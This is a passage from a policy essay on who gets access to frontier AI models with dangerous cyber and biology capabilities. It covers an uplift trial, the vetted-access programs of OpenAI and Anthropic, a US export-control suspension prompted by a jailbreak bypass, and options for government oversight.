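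The uncertainty is large enough to matter to a release decision. For the core sequence, the team estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 such novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 87 would succeed with AI, but the range runs from about 46, which is fewer than with the internet alone, to 155.

The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the organizers simplified some tasks, and nobody joined the steps into one complete project. A real attacker might have more training, more time or helpers, which the trial excluded. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

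The results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of what participants in the 2025 trial asked and what the models answered. The models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A developer therefore can't use the 2025 trial to justify releasing a 2026 model without safeguards.

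Repeating such trials for each generation of models takes money and laboratories. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The two companies may therefore supply most of the money for studying whether their own models create this risk.

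### What tests before release also miss

Defenders of deployment reply that tests fail too. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures in the long-running model that appeared only during real work, and the company later wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

The biology trial supports this reply in one respect. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those scores poorly predicted what novices achieved in the lab. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model. Heavier users were not measurably better at growing cells, and participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. No written test of a model would have shown these results, because they depended on how people used the model.

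But the trial provided evidence about real users without giving the public a dangerous capability. A limited number of participants worked on stand-in tasks under supervision. Access programs for vetted biologists can similarly add evidence from real research, if the biologists' institutions watch for misuse.

Volunteers and vetted scientists aren't trying to cause harm, so neither source shows what malicious people would do. With cyber misuse, a developer can learn some of this from attackers, and society may be able to withstand the harm they do. With a pathogen that could spread, the developer has to base its decision on tests of the model's ability and safeguards, and leave a wide margin for what those tests have missed.

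## Who decides who gets access?

Developers decide how wide that margin should be and who may use their most dangerous models. They follow their own policies and are about as free as other companies to choose their customers. The US government takes part in some of these choices, and in June 2026 it overruled one of them.

### What applicants can find out

Anthropic publishes the more detailed criteria. It sets requirements for testing firms and for in-house red teams, which attack their own employer's systems. An in-house team can document its company's security program with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It can show its own skill with qualifications, public research or a redacted test report. Anthropic may still refuse a team that provides all of this evidence.

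OpenAI names only broad factors for access to Daybreak: identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. It doesn't explain how it weighs them. The ability to strengthen others' security could favour a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library, or a security company with thousands of customers. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee access.

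Rejected applicants learn much less. OpenAI's support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets them reapply but recommends this mainly to those with new evidence. The July version of its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, also had a form for appeals, but the current version has no section on them.

Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal if the same check would wrongly reject the applicant again. Suppose a developer wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 qualified applicants. A reviewer who examines each case afresh and corrects 80% of the mistakes would leave 10 applicants wrongly rejected, while repeating the original check might leave all 50.

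A user on OpenAI's forum describes such a problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. The user had Daybreak Blue for more than a month, then lost it because of what support staff called a technical issue. The user reapplied, as instructed, and failed. Support staff then said they couldn't restore the old result or change the new one. OpenAI says on its help page that it removed access from some Blue accounts after correcting an error in its verification process. If that error had let in people who didn't qualify, refusing the user's new application may have been right, but the user had no way to find out.

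In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check but still didn't get access, and support staff couldn't find out why. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. Nobody has confirmed either story, but both fit OpenAI's description of what its support staff can do. Neither company's help pages say how many applicants it rejects or give the usual reasons, so outsiders can't tell how common such mistakes are.

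CNA reports that the US government helps vet applicants for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's help page doesn't name the agency or explain whether it can veto an applicant.

### Which defenders are left out

The first Glasswing partners were mainly large technology, security and finance firms. In June Anthropic acknowledged that this group underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it added members from those industries. Starting with big software companies was defensible because their fixes protect everyone who installs the updates, but it did less for a water company whose weaknesses are in its own old equipment.

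The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that researchers feel Daybreak Blue leaves them behind attackers with open-weight models. OpenAI's own list of models gives this view some support.

| OpenAI model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Same safeguards as the public | Fewer refusals |
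| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a researcher working alone faces the same refusals as the public on OpenAI's newest general models. In OpenAI's September tests, the public version of Astra blocked most of the ordinary security work that a version meant for Blue users completed. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

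Anthropic gives individuals more, because Defense Access relaxes some safeguards even on its latest model, Mythos 5.2.

The researchers can download the same open-weight models as the attackers, so they are not strictly worse equipped. Their better argument is that they get too little in return for proving who they are.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent maintainers have to cope with whatever automated tools find in their code. Cost is not the main obstacle to the lower tiers, since an individual needs only a paid plan and a hardware key for Daybreak Blue. O'Shei's argument fits the higher tiers better, because both companies generally keep those for organizations, and many volunteer projects have no company behind them.

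The developers have responded mostly with subsidies and free services. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Anthropic has also set aside $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. According to the news site StateScoop, smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each in credits, so the $15 million would cover 150 full grants. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure. Both companies also scan open-source code for free.

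These offers reduce the cost of using a model but don't always give permission to use the best one. The credits for local governments pay for Anthropic's public models, not Mythos. OpenAI warns applicants on its form *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that expressing interest doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

### How the US government stopped Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. But it left the government's other legal powers in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

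Anthropic received the department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

The department had used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also cover access by a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known time the US has applied these controls to a particular frontier model.

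Export controls did not fit this problem well. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the bypass Amazon researchers had found, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders.

Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that regulators would halt almost all new releases if they applied the same standard to everyone. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, though its tests of weaker models do suggest that the bypass added little. The government may have had other evidence, but it gave the public no detailed explanation.

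Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that members of the US House from both parties wrote on 18 June to demand the directive's legal justification.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

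Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. If Anthropic's tests are right, those requests are blocked to stop a technique that had given attackers nothing new.

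According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was still unclear how these changes dealt with foreign nationals, whom the directive had named. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It noted after the episode that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action.

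### Access outside the United States

The suspension showed how much foreign defenders depend on the US government for access. When Mythos 5 first returned, only organizations in the United States could use it, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners.

Anthropic's June announcement names no foreign bank, regulator or government among those partners. The clearest named case of a foreign public body with early access is the UK AI Security Institute. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes how the British and American institutes tested early versions of its classifiers, some of them before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found a range of weaknesses. The British institute also tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Access for evaluation improves the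 product but doesn't by itself fix software in British hospitals or banks.

A foreign bank that wants to test payment systems faces a further difficulty. Testing the infrastructure for transfers between banks falls under Anthropic's Specialized tier, so the US government would help review its application. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) asked in October whether the US review system prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The rules were still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell. This uncertainty gives foreign organizations a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so American restrictions may push some defenders towards a rival's products.

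### What governments can require

Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that an earlier proposal had allowed 90 days.

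The government finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it in a preview that largely excluded open-source developers. Small developers therefore had to prepare for rules that their biggest competitors already knew.

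Lawyers and policy writers doubt that the system is entirely voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the procedures it creates for review before release. Conner describes the result as de facto licensing. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June supports their view. While Fable was suspended, OpenAI released the model only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. A company has good reason to agree to such a request when a rival has just lost its main product.

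Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to remove a dangerous model from the European market, but not to make an American developer admit a European bank to its access program.

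US state laws mostly require disclosure. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The future of these laws is uncertain because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The newest American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes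 that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies under existing law.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These promises mainly concern whether models break into systems on their own.

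| Law or agreement | What it provides | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government testing before release and a joint choice of partners | No |
| US export controls | Orders to stop access by foreign nationals | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Information, evaluations, restrictions, withdrawal and fines | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Yes, New York's from January 2027 |
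| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board review | No |

None of these gives a rejected defender a way to appeal.

### Three ways to choose users

Developers could go on choosing users themselves. An independent body could instead accredit suitable people and organizations, or a public authority could license access.

| | Developer's choice | Independent accreditation | Public licensing |
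|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to weeks for most tiers | Quick for firms that already have a certificate, slow for others | Can stop a release in hours but may take weeks to permit one |
| Expertise | Knows the model and sees how people use it | Knows the applicants' profession | Knows about threats and essential services |
| Conflicts of interest | Earns money from users and may compete with them | Earns fees from the firms it approves | May favour domestic firms or its own intelligence agencies |
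| Accountability | Mostly the developer's own terms | Published standards and appeals, if the scheme includes them | Courts and legislatures, if the rules are public |

Besides wanting more customers, a developer can have a conflict of interest because it competes with the companies seeking access. Anthropic sells a scanning tool, Claude Security, and decides which other companies may build defensive products on its restricted models. A refusal might protect the public, Anthropic's sales or both, and a rejected competitor would find it hard to tell which.

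Accreditation already helps decide who gets access. Anthropic accepts a certificate from CREST, an industry body, or CHECK, a British government scheme, as proof that a firm does penetration testing. If every developer accepted the same certificates, a firm could prove its competence once instead of to each developer separately. But established firms could benefit from standards that keep newcomers out, and volunteer maintainers would need an inexpensive way to qualify without an employer.

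Public licensing has the strongest claim to legitimacy because elected governments, unlike companies, are accountable for national security. But the American experience so far counts against it. The Commerce Department stopped Fable without a public standard, and the NSA's test is classified. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it may sometimes want to preserve flaws that defenders want to fix.

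A combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. Accreditors could check who applicants are and what they do. Developers could set the technical limits and suspend suspicious accounts, which they can do faster than anyone else. A public authority with published rules could stop dangerous releases, and an independent reviewer could hear complaints about refusals. That reviewer could have told the Daybreak Blue user whether OpenAI's mistake was granting access or revoking it.
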